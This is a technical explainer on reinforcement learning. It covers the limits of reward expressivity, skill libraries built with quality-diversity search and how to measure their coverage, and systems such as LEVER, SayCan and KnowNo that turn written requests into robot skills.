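Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use an equivalent example, where the agent must take a different action in each of two states. They also mention a grid world where the task is to always move in the same direction. A limp has the same structure, since either leg will do but it has to be the same leg every time. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, they found that in nearly all conditions rewards could express only some of the sets,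 and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

The user could pick a side. A reward of 1 for every pass on the left makes "always left" the only optimal policy, and one acceptable behaviour is often all the user needs. The difficulty returns when the same reward has to work in different surroundings. If a box blocks the right side of the first pillar, the humanoid has to start on the left, so it should also go left at the second pillar, which requires $b_L > b_R$. If the box blocks the left side instead, it should go right at both, which requires $b_R > b_L$. No single reward meets both conditions, although each layout has a reward that suits it. Abel and colleagues prove that this can happen in general.

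They also give an efficient test of whether a suitable reward exists. The test takes a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. It computes how often these policies, and policies that differ from them by one action, visit each state. It then solves a set of linear inequalities, and either finds a reward or reports that there is none. A report that no reward exists would warn the user without depending on any learned features. However, the test applies to environments with a finite number of states, and someone who could list every acceptable way of walking as if tired would have little need to prompt a library.

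### What memory repairs

The pillar problem disappears if the state also records which side the humanoid passed the last pillar on. If choosing that side again earns a reward of 1, both consistent policies receive it at every pillar after the first, and the inconsistent ones never do. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues later resolved their own example by building a richer state. Another option is a reward machine, which records past events and changes the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can correctly rank the policies in an example of this kind, while rewards on single steps cannot.

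Keeping several rewards separate can also work and needs no memory. Suppose one score counts passes on the right of the first pillar and on the left of the second, and another counts the opposite choices. In each lap, a consistent policy gets 1 on both scores, while an inconsistent one gets 2 on one and 0 on the other. Requiring at least 1 on both leaves only the consistent policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state), some set of separate rewards characterises it.

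Many signs of tiredness can be recognised without any memory of earlier movement. Meta Motivo's state includes the position and speed of each body part, so a reward can favour drooping shoulders or a slowly swinging leg. It can't favour a pause after every twenty steps, or a pace that drops over ten minutes, because the state contains neither a step count nor a clock. A designer would have to add these before training.

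BFM-Zero gives its policy a short history of observations and actions, which helps the robot adapt to conditions it can't sense directly, such as friction. But its backward features depend only on the current moment, so a reward prompt still scores one moment at a time.

### Objectives on all the states visited

A user could instead score the whole pattern of visits. For the pillars, let $p$ be the share of passes on the left, and let the objective be $(2p-1)^2$. Both consistent policies score 1, and the two inconsistent ones score 0. No reward on single steps can produce these scores, because a sum of such rewards is linear in the visits, whereas this objective is highest at both $p=0$ and $p=1$ and lower in between.

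*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets users set any smooth objective of this kind at test time. The standard forward-backward method can fail here because it may learn only deterministic policies. In the paper's example, there is one state with two actions, and the objective is to use both equally often. The best policy chooses each action with probability one half, but a library trained on ordinary rewards may contain only policies that repeat one action.

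Their method, Soft FB, adds a bonus for randomness during training. The bonus is the entropy $\mathcal{H}$, which is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and largest for one that chooses evenly. A short calculation shows why this helps. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some chance, and use $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ as the reward. In each state, another policy $\pi'$ then earns on average

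$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}[\log \pi(a \mid s)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi') = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi'$ equals $\pi$. Every such policy is therefore the best one for some reward plus the bonus. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, with perfect training and enough features, the library contains a policy whose score is as close as we like to the best possible on any smooth objective.

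The system still has to find that policy. In the first tests, it drew 1,024 random task vectors, predicted where each policy would take the agent, and kept the one with the best predicted score. The test environment was very simple, with the agent choosing a point on a plane and staying there. Both methods used the same kind of prediction model. Soft FB scored 0.90 for exploring widely, compared with 0.37 for the standard method. On a task with a constraint, it averaged 0.65 and the standard method scored 0, though the results varied greatly across three training runs. The two methods scored equally on ordinary rewards.

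Bagatella and colleagues also tried matching the behaviour of an expert, which is closer to imitating a style. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, where lower is better. For a simulated two-legged walker copying an expert with some random variation, the mismatch in states and actions together fell from 9.40 to 1.48, but the mismatch in states alone hardly changed, from 5.35 to 5.25. The states-only result is more relevant to style, because people judge a walk by the body's movements, not its motor commands. The mismatch in states alone did fall for a running cheetah and a four-legged robot, by about 1 and 0.8. None of the tests used a humanoid.

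Scoring visits also leaves out their order. A walk with a pause after every twenty steps can have the same visits as one with all its pauses at the end. The visits are averaged over many episodes, too. A humanoid that picks a side at random at the start of each episode and keeps to it does exactly what the user asked, but on average half its passes are on the left, so it scores 0, the same as one that picks a side at random at every pillar.

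### Showing or describing the style

It may be easier to show the system a tired walk than to define one. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists fast imitation from a few demonstrations among the established uses of these models. In the simplest version, the system averages the backward features over the $n$ states of a clip, which is the same as using a particular reward:

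$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[B(s)\,r(s)\right], \qquad r(s) = \frac{\text{share of the clip in state } s}{\text{share of the training data in state } s}$$

The reward is highest for states that are common in the clip and rare elsewhere. With a clip, the user doesn't have to write a reward function, but the clip only selects a policy already in the library, so it doesn't expand the range of behaviours the library can express. The average also discards the order of the states, so three slow steps followed by three quick ones would get nearly the same task vector as alternating slow and quick steps.

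To follow a clip in order, BFM-Zero computes a new task vector at each moment from the next few states in the clip. This enlarges the expressible set, much as changing the weights does for the option keyboard, because the clip provides the memory that the state lacks and so lets the humanoid switch policies at the right times. But the humanoid is then copying one performance, and a clip of a tired person on flat ground doesn't show how the same person would climb stairs.

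A clip can also lie outside what the library can follow. Meta Motivo followed 96% of the unseen clips from a large collection called KIT, but only 24% of those from a collection of handball movements. The method trained on individual clips followed all the handball clips, so the movements were possible.

Users can also mix styles. Li and colleagues found that BFM-Zero places similar styles of movement close together in the space of task vectors. When they took a point halfway between two task vectors, the robot produced a recognisable intermediate movement. A user could look for a tired walk between a slow walk and a stoop, though it may not lie there.

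Language would be the most natural way to ask. Tirinzoni and colleagues leave it to future work and suggest that a separate model could turn the words into a motion for the humanoid to follow. Li and colleagues expect that language could work through reward functions. Either way, the user is choosing from behaviours the humanoid can already produce. Interpreting the words also adds another possible source of error, since the separate model might turn "tired" into "drunk" and the humanoid might then follow the wrong motion accurately.

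### Judging the result

Tirinzoni and colleagues asked 50 people to compare clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 on the same tasks. On the reward tasks, the raters judged the two about equally successful, although TD3 earned much more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. For target poses, the figures were 69% and 6%. Part of TD3's lead in reward therefore came from things the raters didn't value, which is good evidence that task scores don't measure the manner of moving.

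The comparison with TD3 is weaker evidence about style. TD3 never saw any human movement, so it was easy to beat on this measure. The raters also judged whether the movement looked human, and a cheerful walk looks as human as a tired one. A more direct test would show people the clip without the request and ask them to choose between, say, tired, cautious and injured. Researchers could then compare their answers with those for recordings of actors given the same instruction.

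Automatic measures handle timing poorly. The earth mover's distance is the smallest total change needed to turn one collection of poses into another, regardless of when each pose occurs. A stricter measure counts a clip as followed only if the humanoid stays close to it from start to finish. The two can disagree sharply. Among methods trained on single clips, the one with the lowest distance on the unseen set, 1.09, followed only 23% of the clips, while another had a distance of 1.14 and followed 94%. The distance ignores rhythm, which is much of what makes a walk look tired, and the stricter measure would reject a convincing tired walk for being half a step late.

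The discriminator could also serve as a measure, because it already scores how closely a movement resembles the recordings. It can penalise a raised head or pauses that are too frequent, but not pauses in the wrong places, because it receives only one state at a time. It also compares the humanoid only with clips that match the given task vector. If the request for a tired walk retrieves the task vector of an ordinary stroll, the humanoid will stroll and the discriminator will score it highly.

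## A walking robot's repertoire: measuring how much a library covers

How much a library covers depends on which requests people count, as Meta Motivo's uneven results on unseen clips showed. Researchers in quality-diversity optimisation, which builds large collections of good but varied solutions, measure coverage more systematically by dividing the possible behaviours into cells and counting how many the library fills. An influential early example is a library of gaits for a six-legged robot.

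### A gait for every way of using six legs

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, wanted a damaged robot to find a new way of walking within minutes, without first diagnosing the damage. The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers determine how they move. The team described each gait by the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground, and rounded each share to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. For each cell, the library keeps the gait that carries a simulated robot farthest forward in five seconds.

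Nobody knows in advance which of the 36 numbers will produce a given pattern of leg contact, so the team could not fill the cells one by one. They used a search algorithm called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in more detail:

1. Simulate some random gaits and put each one in the cell that matches its leg contact.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its gait and randomly change some of the numbers.
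3. Simulate the new gait and find its cell.
4. Store the new gait if the cell is empty or holds a slower one. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

A small change to a good gait often produces a good gait of a different kind, so filled cells help the search to fill others. After 20 million simulated gaits, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 cells, or 83%, with an average speed of 0.22 metres per second. Random sampling filled 55%, with an average speed of 0.06 metres per second. The team ran the search for 40 million gaits to build each library for the real robot, which took about two weeks, but a robot design needs only one library.

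### Recovering from damage

The composition rule only selects stored gaits. When the robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, then uses the result to correct its predictions for similar gaits. After one test of a gait $\chi$, the predicted speed of another gait $x$ is approximately

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,\chi)\,\left(\text{measured speed} - P(\chi)\right)$$

where $P$ is the speed in simulation, and $k$ falls from 1 for gaits with the same leg contact towards 0 for very different ones. Suppose the robot tests a gait with a predicted speed of 0.35 and reaches only 0.05. With the team's settings, $k$ is about 0.75 for a gait one grid step away, so a neighbour's prediction falls from 0.34 to about 0.11. The prediction for a very different gait stays close to 0.30, so the robot will probably test that one next. It stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest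 speed it still predicts for any gait.

Cully and colleagues tested four kinds of damage on the real robot, ranging from one shortened leg to two missing legs. With a standard hand-designed gait, the damaged robot walked at only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second. The new gaits it found had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24, and finding one typically took about a minute and eight tests. In simulation, even testing stored gaits at random worked fairly well, reaching 0.21 after 17 tests, against 0.26 for the full method. Searching the 36 numbers directly reached 0.04 at best. These results are good evidence that a large library can serve requests that nobody planned for.

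However, the 90% rule compares each gait only with others in the library. If every gait in the library is slow on the damaged robot, the predictions keep falling until a slow gait satisfies the rule. The robot then stops searching, with no sign that a faster gait may exist outside the library.

Another experiment used a fixed target, so failures were visible. A robot arm with eight joints had to move its gripper to within 5 cm of the centre of a bin, using a library that stored one arm pose for each gripper position. The arm succeeded in every run for 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. Cully and colleagues explain that the library lacked the poses needed in those two cases, mainly because of how they had defined its cells. The arm can reach many positions in several ways, but for each position the library kept only the pose whose joint angles were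 most similar to each other.

### How 90% coverage becomes 9%

Coverage can mislead when the user cares about something the grid leaves out. Suppose a grid has ten step lengths and ten body heights, and a library of gaits fills 90 of the 100 cells, for a coverage of 90%. If the user also cares about noise, adding ten noise levels gives the grid 1,000 cells. Each stored gait has one noise level, so the same 90 gaits fill at most 90 cells, or 9%.

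The search can make this worse. If MAP-Elites finds a quiet gait for a cell that already holds a faster, louder one, it discards the quiet gait. If fast gaits tend to be loud, the library may end up with no quiet gaits, even though the search found some.

Coverage also depends on the size of the cells. Halving the step-length and height intervals gives 400 cells, of which the 90 gaits can fill at most 22.5%. Merging the original cells in blocks of four leaves 25, and the same gaits could fill them all. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) uses 512 cells for two kinds of task and 1,024 for a third, so a collection of 512 solutions could fill every cell for the first two but at most half for the third.

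Some cells may also be impossible to fill. Mouret and Clune note that a cell can be empty because no solution exists or because the search missed it, and they define coverage as a share of the cells that a solution could fill. The arm's library, for example, filled about 11,200 of 20,000 cells, or 56%. But the arm is 62 cm long, and the grid covers a rectangle of 1.4 by 0.7 metres. If the arm's base is at the middle of a long side, the gripper can reach at most 62% of the rectangle, so the library covers at least 91% of the positions within reach. In most problems, nobody can work out in advance how many cells can be filled.

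### What other measures assume

Coverage counts a cell as filled even if its gait barely moves the robot. The QD-score instead adds up the quality of the solutions in all the filled cells. In the comparison on the six-legged robot, MAP-Elites filled 1.5 times as many cells as random sampling, but the total speed of its gaits was about 5.5 times as high. Both measures assume that a user will ask for a particular cell and that all cells matter equally. The QD-score also lets high quality make up for empty cells, so 50 gaits at 0.4 metres per second and 100 gaits at 0.2 both score 20. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) warns that without a predefined grid, the sum may favour clusters of good solutions in one region.

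When users request a balance between objectives, researchers often measure coverage by the volume under the trade-off front. This is the volume of all outcomes, above a chosen reference point, that some library policy matches or beats on every objective. For the policies that scored (10, 0) and (0, 10) on brevity and detail, the area measured from (0, 0) is zero. Adding the paragraph policy, which scored (4, 4), raises it to 16, so a compromise that no weights select can still increase the measure. The relative gain depends heavily on the reference point. Measured from (−10, −10), the same addition raises the area only from 300 to 316. The measure also assumes that more of each objective is always better, so it doesn't suit a user who wants an exact amount.

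If requests are task vectors, researchers can measure regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return the library achieves. When the system picks one policy from the library, the regret for a task vector $w$ is

$$\text{regret}(w) = \max_{\pi}\, \psi^{\pi} \cdot w \;-\; \max_i\, \psi^{\pi_i} \cdot w$$

The first maximum is over all possible policies and the second is over the library. A convex coverage set has zero regret for every weighting. Calculating average regret requires assuming how likely each task vector is, whereas calculating worst-case regret requires only a list or range of allowed vectors.

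Suppose a robot can divide its time between sun and shade, and the two features are the shares of time it spends in each. Task vectors have a length of 1, and every direction is equally likely:

| Library | Lowest return | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sun | −1 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Half the time in each | −0.71 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Always sun; always shade | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

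The library with two policies serves every request perfectly, because the best policy is always to stay wherever the weight is higher. Its lowest return is negative only because some requests penalise sun and shade equally, and the robot has to be in one or the other. Only the largest regret distinguishes all three libraries, since the lowest return is the same for this library and the half-and-half policy, and average regret is the same for the two libraries with a single policy.

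The best possible return is usually hard to compute. The set of achievable feature totals that Brantley and colleagues calculate would provide it, but only for small problems.

Other measures compare the policies with one another and make no assumption about requests. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) reports the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct behaviours in a collection. For $n$ policies, it is

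$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by $n$. Two completely different gaits score 2. Adding 98 copies of one of them lowers the score to about 1.06, although the robot can still do everything it could before.

### Adding a policy for the worst-served request

A measure of coverage can also guide the choice of which policy to train next. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, aim to raise the lowest return of a library. Their algorithm has four steps:

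1. Train a policy for a random task vector.
2. Find the task vector, of length at most 1, for which the best return in the library is lowest.
3. Train a new policy for that task vector.
4. If the new policy does better there than the library, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 takes little computation compared with training a policy. Zahavy and colleagues prove that each new policy raises the lowest return, and that when the algorithm stops, no single extra policy could raise it further. The proof assumes the system picks one policy for the whole task. GPI does at least as well, so the lowest return is also a lower bound for GPI.

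If the sun-and-shade robot starts with "always sun", the algorithm adds "always shade" and then stops, which leaves no regret. But a library with only the half-and-half policy would also pass the stopping test, even though its regret can be as high as 0.71. The algorithm avoids that library here because it starts with the best policy for a random task vector, and that policy is almost certainly "always sun" or "always shade". The guarantee covers only the lowest return, not regret.

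In a 10-by-10 grid with several kinds of item, Zahavy and colleagues compared their algorithm with training on random task vectors and with training on one feature at a time. They scored each library by its average return on 500 random task vectors, all inside the reward span. Their algorithm was not designed to maximise this average, but it needed only four policies to reach 0.1, while the other methods needed seven and nine.

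### Why diverse skills leave out many best policies

Some methods train a library without any rewards, by making its skills as easy as possible to tell apart. They often maximise the mutual information between the skill $z$ and the states $s$ it visits:

$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho(s \mid z)$ is the share of time that skill $z$ spends in state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $\rho(s)$ is the average over all skills. The measure is high if each skill visits states that the others rarely visit.

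Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that such a library generally doesn't contain a best policy for every reward, however many skills the designer asks for. When mutual information is at its maximum, all the skills in use are equally far from the average, because otherwise replacing a closer skill with a farther one would increase it. In a world with $|S|$ states, the average has $|S| - 1$ free values because its shares add up to 1, and the common distance brings the number of unknowns to $|S|$. Each skill adds an equation, so barring a coincidence there can be at most $|S|$ different skills.

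Serving every reward can require up to $|A|^{|S|}$ policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With ten states and four actions, a complete library could need about a million policies, while the library has at most ten different skills, and any added beyond those would be duplicates.

The proof excludes coincidences such as the corridor with ten junctions. All 1,024 walks are equally far from their average, so a library could keep them all. But a library with only "always left" and "always right" has the same average and the same mutual information. Maximising mutual information therefore does not favour the full set, even though each of the other 1,022 walks is the single best one for some request.

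The missing policies matter less when the system can build them with GPI, as it can in the corridor. The skills can also be a good starting point for further training. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the skills' average state distribution is the best starting point for the worst-case reward when learning is penalised by the KL divergence from that starting point. They acknowledge that this model is idealised, because it assumes that the agent can change its state distribution directly.

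### Choosing what counts as different

Measuring coverage with a grid requires choosing behaviour descriptors, the quantities that define the grid's cells. The choice doesn't always matter. The six-legged robot recovered about equally well with many different descriptors, including six picked at random from a list of 63. But the goal was always to walk forward quickly, and many kinds of variety help with that. The choice matters more to a user who cares how the robot walks.

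People can often see that two movements differ without being able to say which quantity differs. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore learns the descriptors from people's judgements. On a set of simulated control tasks, these descriptors matched human requirements much better than descriptors learned from data alone. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) takes a similar approach and reports results comparable to those with hand-made descriptors. Learned descriptors can still miss how loud a gait is if the people judging it never hear it.

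More recent methods try to avoid these judgements. *AutoQD* (2025) derives descriptors from the states that policies visit. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) also learns its own descriptors, but still measures coverage on a hand-coded grid. The grid makes the comparison with other methods fair, but a person still decides which differences count.

A language model can also propose the descriptors. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) addresses the problem that a robot may have to grasp a mug by its handle or turn on a tap at low flow, although its designer only asked for "grasp" or "turn on". GPT-4o reads the task description and suggests four moments, such as the first contact with the mug, and four quantities to measure, such as the gripper's position. Pairing each moment with each quantity gives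 16 grids, which the search tries to fill.

The team then measured each library on a separate grid written by an expert, using only motions that succeeded at the task:

| Task and method | Successful motions | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug, 16 grids | 403 | 376 |
| Grasp a mug, one grid from the language model | 145 | 141 |
| Grasp a mug, expert's grid | 6 | 6 |
| Push a mug, 16 grids | 85,518 | 141 |
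| Push a mug, one grid from the language model | 4,028 | 138 |
| Push a mug, expert's grid | 110 | 110 |

For pushing, the full method found 21 times as many motions as the version that used a single grid from the language model, but filled only 2% more cells, so the number of motions is a poor guide to coverage. For grasping, searching with the expert's grid gave the worst results when measured on that same grid, so a grid that measures variety well can still work badly for search. Garrabé and colleagues expect the expert's grid to catch up in longer searches.

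*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* also uses these searches to look for varied behaviours inside a behavioural foundation model, running MAP-Elites on task vectors instead of network parameters. One version blends the task vectors of two stored behaviours to reach empty cells. This helped most on the harder tasks, steering an ant through a maze and moving a cube, while blending the parameters of ordinary networks gave no consistent benefit. But the model stays frozen, so the search can only find behaviours the model can already produce.

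The same experiments show that a library can contain a behaviour long before a user can reliably retrieve it. In two tests, the QD-score rose sharply in the first 40,000 training steps and soon levelled off, but the policies the model retrieved for a given reward kept improving long after that. The paper's explanation is that the model acquires varied behaviours early but takes longer to learn which one suits a reward. High coverage in a search is therefore weak evidence that the system will return the right behaviour for a given request.

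### What a coverage figure must state

Readers can use a coverage percentage only if they know which requests it counts and how they are weighted. For a grid, they need to know the descriptors, the number of cells and whether the total includes cells that may be impossible to fill. For task vectors, they need to know the features, the allowed weights and whether the figure is an average or a worst case. They also need to know how good a behaviour has to be to count, which composition rule the system uses, and whether the system found the behaviour from the user's request or by a separate search.

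For the six-legged robot, "83% coverage" could be expanded to "After 20 million simulated trials, the library had a gait for 83% of 15,625 combinations of leg contact, some of which may be impossible. Each gait is the fastest found for its combination when an undamaged robot walks forward on flat ground, and the average speed is 0.22 metres per second." A user who wants the robot to turn, climb stairs or walk quietly would know that the figure doesn't apply to their request.

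## Answering a written request from a fixed set of skills

Someone who wants a robot to move quietly will probably describe what they want without first checking what its skills cover, and the system has to work out which skills to use. Turning the request into movement takes several steps, and part of the request can be lost at each one. LEVER, which Vitenko and colleagues built to answer written requests from stored policies, is a useful example because it keeps these steps separate.

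### From a sentence to a policy

Suppose a user types "Find the fastest exit and collect as much gold as possible". LEVER handles the request as follows:

1. A small language model splits the sentence into subtasks, here reaching the exit quickly and collecting the most gold.
2. For each subtask, the system searches the library for policies with similar descriptions. A description records a policy's training objective and environment.
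3. The system predicts how much reward each retrieved policy would earn. It first summarises the policy as a behavioural embedding, a list of numbers derived from its successor features in a fixed set of states. A second model, trained on the embeddings and recorded returns of other policies, turns those numbers into a predicted return.
4. The system adds the action values of selected policies to make composites, and predicts their returns in the same way.
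5. It returns the candidate with the highest prediction.

Vitenko and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which policies to combine. Targeted search takes the top policy for each subtask, and exhaustive search tries every combination. Hybrid search keeps the top $k$ policies for each subtask and tries every combination of those. With three subtasks and ten retrieved policies for each, targeted search builds one composite, exhaustive search builds 1,000, and hybrid search with $k = 3$ builds 27. In the experiments, returns rose quickly as $k$ increased from 1 but soon levelled off, so the team used $k = 3$. Exhaustive search often took longer than training a new policy.

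### What the grid worlds test

The tests used grids of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 squares, with an exit, gold, obstacles, hazards and a lever. Each policy in the library pursued one of four goals: reaching the exit, collecting gold, avoiding hazards or reaching the lever before leaving. The requests combined two, three or all four goals. For comparison, the team trained new policies for 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 episodes on the combined rewards.

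With $\gamma = 0$, targeted and hybrid search came close to the newly trained policies and sometimes beat them, usually in much less time. Composition is easy in this case because an action's value is just its immediate reward:

$$\sum_i Q_i(s,a) = \sum_i R_i(s,a) = R_{\text{new}}(s,a)$$

The sum is therefore exact wherever the records cover the action. The composites did worse with $\gamma = 0.99$, where each value is based on a different future. The same mismatch occurred when a robot averaged its reaching and avoiding skills.

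The result for $\gamma = 0$ is weak evidence that the composite serves the request well, because the newly trained policies it matched also used $\gamma = 0$ and so ignored later rewards. Suppose a step towards the exit earns 1 immediately, while a step towards the gold loses 1 but leads to a reward of 10 three steps later. Both the composite and the newly trained policy would head for the exit. Vitenko and colleagues reduce this problem by rewarding progress along the way, which often makes the immediate reward a good guide.

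They also ran every stored policy on the combined task and used the best result as an upper bound. When the policies were neural networks, the system's choice consistently scored below this bound, so the library contained a better policy than the one the system returned, although the scores were close on the larger grid with one type of network. Vitenko and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in retrieval and ranking, together with approximate composition in the neural-network tests.

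The name "upper bound" is a little misleading, since a composite can outperform all the policies it combines, and the best possible policy for the request could be better still. A small gap to the best stored policy therefore indicates that the system searched its library well, but the library may have been wrong for the request.

### Where parts of the request drop out

A request can first lose meaning when the system splits it into subtasks. "Leave quickly, and pick up gold only if it's on your way" could easily become the same two subtasks as the original request. LEVER's formula allows different weights, but the experiments give every subtask a weight of 1, so the two requests would then produce the same behaviour.

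Equal weights also penalise delay more when a request has more goals, because each goal adds its own small penalty per step. A user who adds "and avoid the hazards" therefore increases the penalty for every detour.

Retrieval can lose part of a request if no policy description mentions it. If the user asks the agent to leave quietly, the closest descriptions will probably be of policies for reaching the exit. A similarity search returns the closest match even when no description fits the whole request, so "quietly" may have no effect.

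LEVER is also limited to state-action pairs that all the selected policies have recorded. If four policies have each recorded a random 90% of the pairs, only about 66% of the pairs appear in all four records. LEVER cannot recover the rest, which might include the only safe way past a hazard.

Finally, the system outputs its top candidate however low the predicted return is. A designer could set a minimum, but the right minimum depends on the request. A return of 5 could be excellent in a grid with one piece of gold and poor in a grid with ten. Even a well-chosen minimum wouldn't help with "quietly", because the predicted return doesn't measure noise.

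### Choosing among a kitchen robot's skills

A household robot faces the same problem with physical skills. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, which lets a language model direct a wheeled robot with one arm. The researchers defined 551 skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and used the ones that worked best. At each step, SayCan chooses the skill with the highest product of two scores:

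$$p(\text{skill is useful} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

The first score is the language model's estimate of how likely the skill's description is as the next step in a plan. The second comes from a value function trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot carries out the chosen skill, the system adds it to the plan, and the process repeats until the system selects "done".

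Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge. The scores might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up the sponge, but the product favours finding one first.

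Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74% successfully. Without the feasibility score, it chose a suitable sequence for 67%. In a real office kitchen, the full system chose a suitable sequence for 81% and carried out 60% successfully.

Restricting the language model to a list of skills prevents it from proposing a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. But SayCan selects the skill with the highest product, however low that product is. If no skill suited the request and every usefulness score in the table were 100 times lower, the robot would still find a sponge. It could also select "done" immediately, but it selects "done" after finishing a task too, so the user couldn't tell whether the task was complete or impossible.

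In the researchers' example of a spill, the robot finds a sponge, brings it to the person and stops. That helps, but someone who wanted the robot to clean up still has to wipe up the spill. Ahn and colleagues say that SayCan's main bottleneck is the range and abilities of its skills. After they added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot carried out only 33% of them.

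### Deciding when to ask

SayCan has no way to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) adds one with a method called KnowNo. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The system shuffles the five and asks the model to pick the correct one by letter. The probability the model gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

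The system keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them. To set the threshold, Ren and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns confidence scores into sets of answers with a controlled error rate:

1. Collect $N$ example requests of the kind the robot will receive, and label the correct option for each.
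2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a target error rate of $\varepsilon$, let $\hat q$ be the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new request, keep every option with a confidence of at least $1 - \hat q$.

With 19 examples and a target error rate of 10%, $\hat q$ is the 18th smallest score, because $20 \times 0.9 = 18$. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. The robot then asks if the model gives two options 0.55 and 0.35, but acts if the model gives one option 0.85.

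The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new request comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The system keeps the correct option if the new score is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

This argument does not require a good language model. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour certain letters, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the system asked more questions, so a person had to help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

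The number of examples matters. With eight or fewer, the position needed for a 10% target is beyond the end of the list, so the system has to keep every option and always ask. With 19, the 90% is an average over all the sets of examples the designer might have collected, and about one set in 100 would give a true rate below 70%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so that the target would hold for 99% of possible sets.

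On a real kitchen robot with a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time and needed help in 67% of cases. A simpler rule, which adds options until their total confidence is high enough, needed help in 81% of cases to achieve the same success rate. Without help, the plan was right 62% of the time.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee applies to the set of options, and it extends to the finished task only if the text describes the scene correctly, the person answers accurately, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, actions succeeded about 86% of the time, so the robot completed only 76% of tasks even though 87% of its plans were right.

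"An option not listed here" means an action other than the four steps the language model wrote, not one outside the robot's skill library. A listed step can itself be impossible. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the kitchen has a top drawer and a middle drawer, but the model suggests putting a Coke in the bottom one. The robot may also lack a skill for the action a person supplies after choosing the fifth option.

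A listed skill can also have the right name but work in the wrong way. Suppose a user says, "Put the bowl in the microwave, but don't wake the baby." Someone labelling the examples would probably accept the option "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". If the robot drops the bowl with a clatter, the plan still counts as a success. Adding "quietly" to the option's text wouldn't help unless the word could change how the skill runs. To account for how the robot moves, the designer would have to run the skills during calibration and ask people to judge the results. Ren and colleagues do plan to include the robot's low-level actions in the calibration, but mainly to account for actions that fail.

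Even then, the average could hide poor results on one type of request. If five requests in every 100 specify how to do a task, the robot could get all five wrong and still meet a 90% target.

Ren and colleagues give an example of how a lucky guess can count towards the target. A user asks the robot to put a soda in the drawer without saying which drawer. The system keeps only the top drawer as an option and acts without asking. The user did mean the top drawer, but the researchers attribute the choice to the language model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have put the soda in the wrong one without warning.

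### Declining a request that no skill fits

A system that can refuse requests can make two kinds of mistake: a false acceptance, where it acts on a request it should have declined or questioned, and a false refusal, where it declines one it could have carried out. A system can easily eliminate either kind alone by always refusing or always acting, so a useful test has to measure both.

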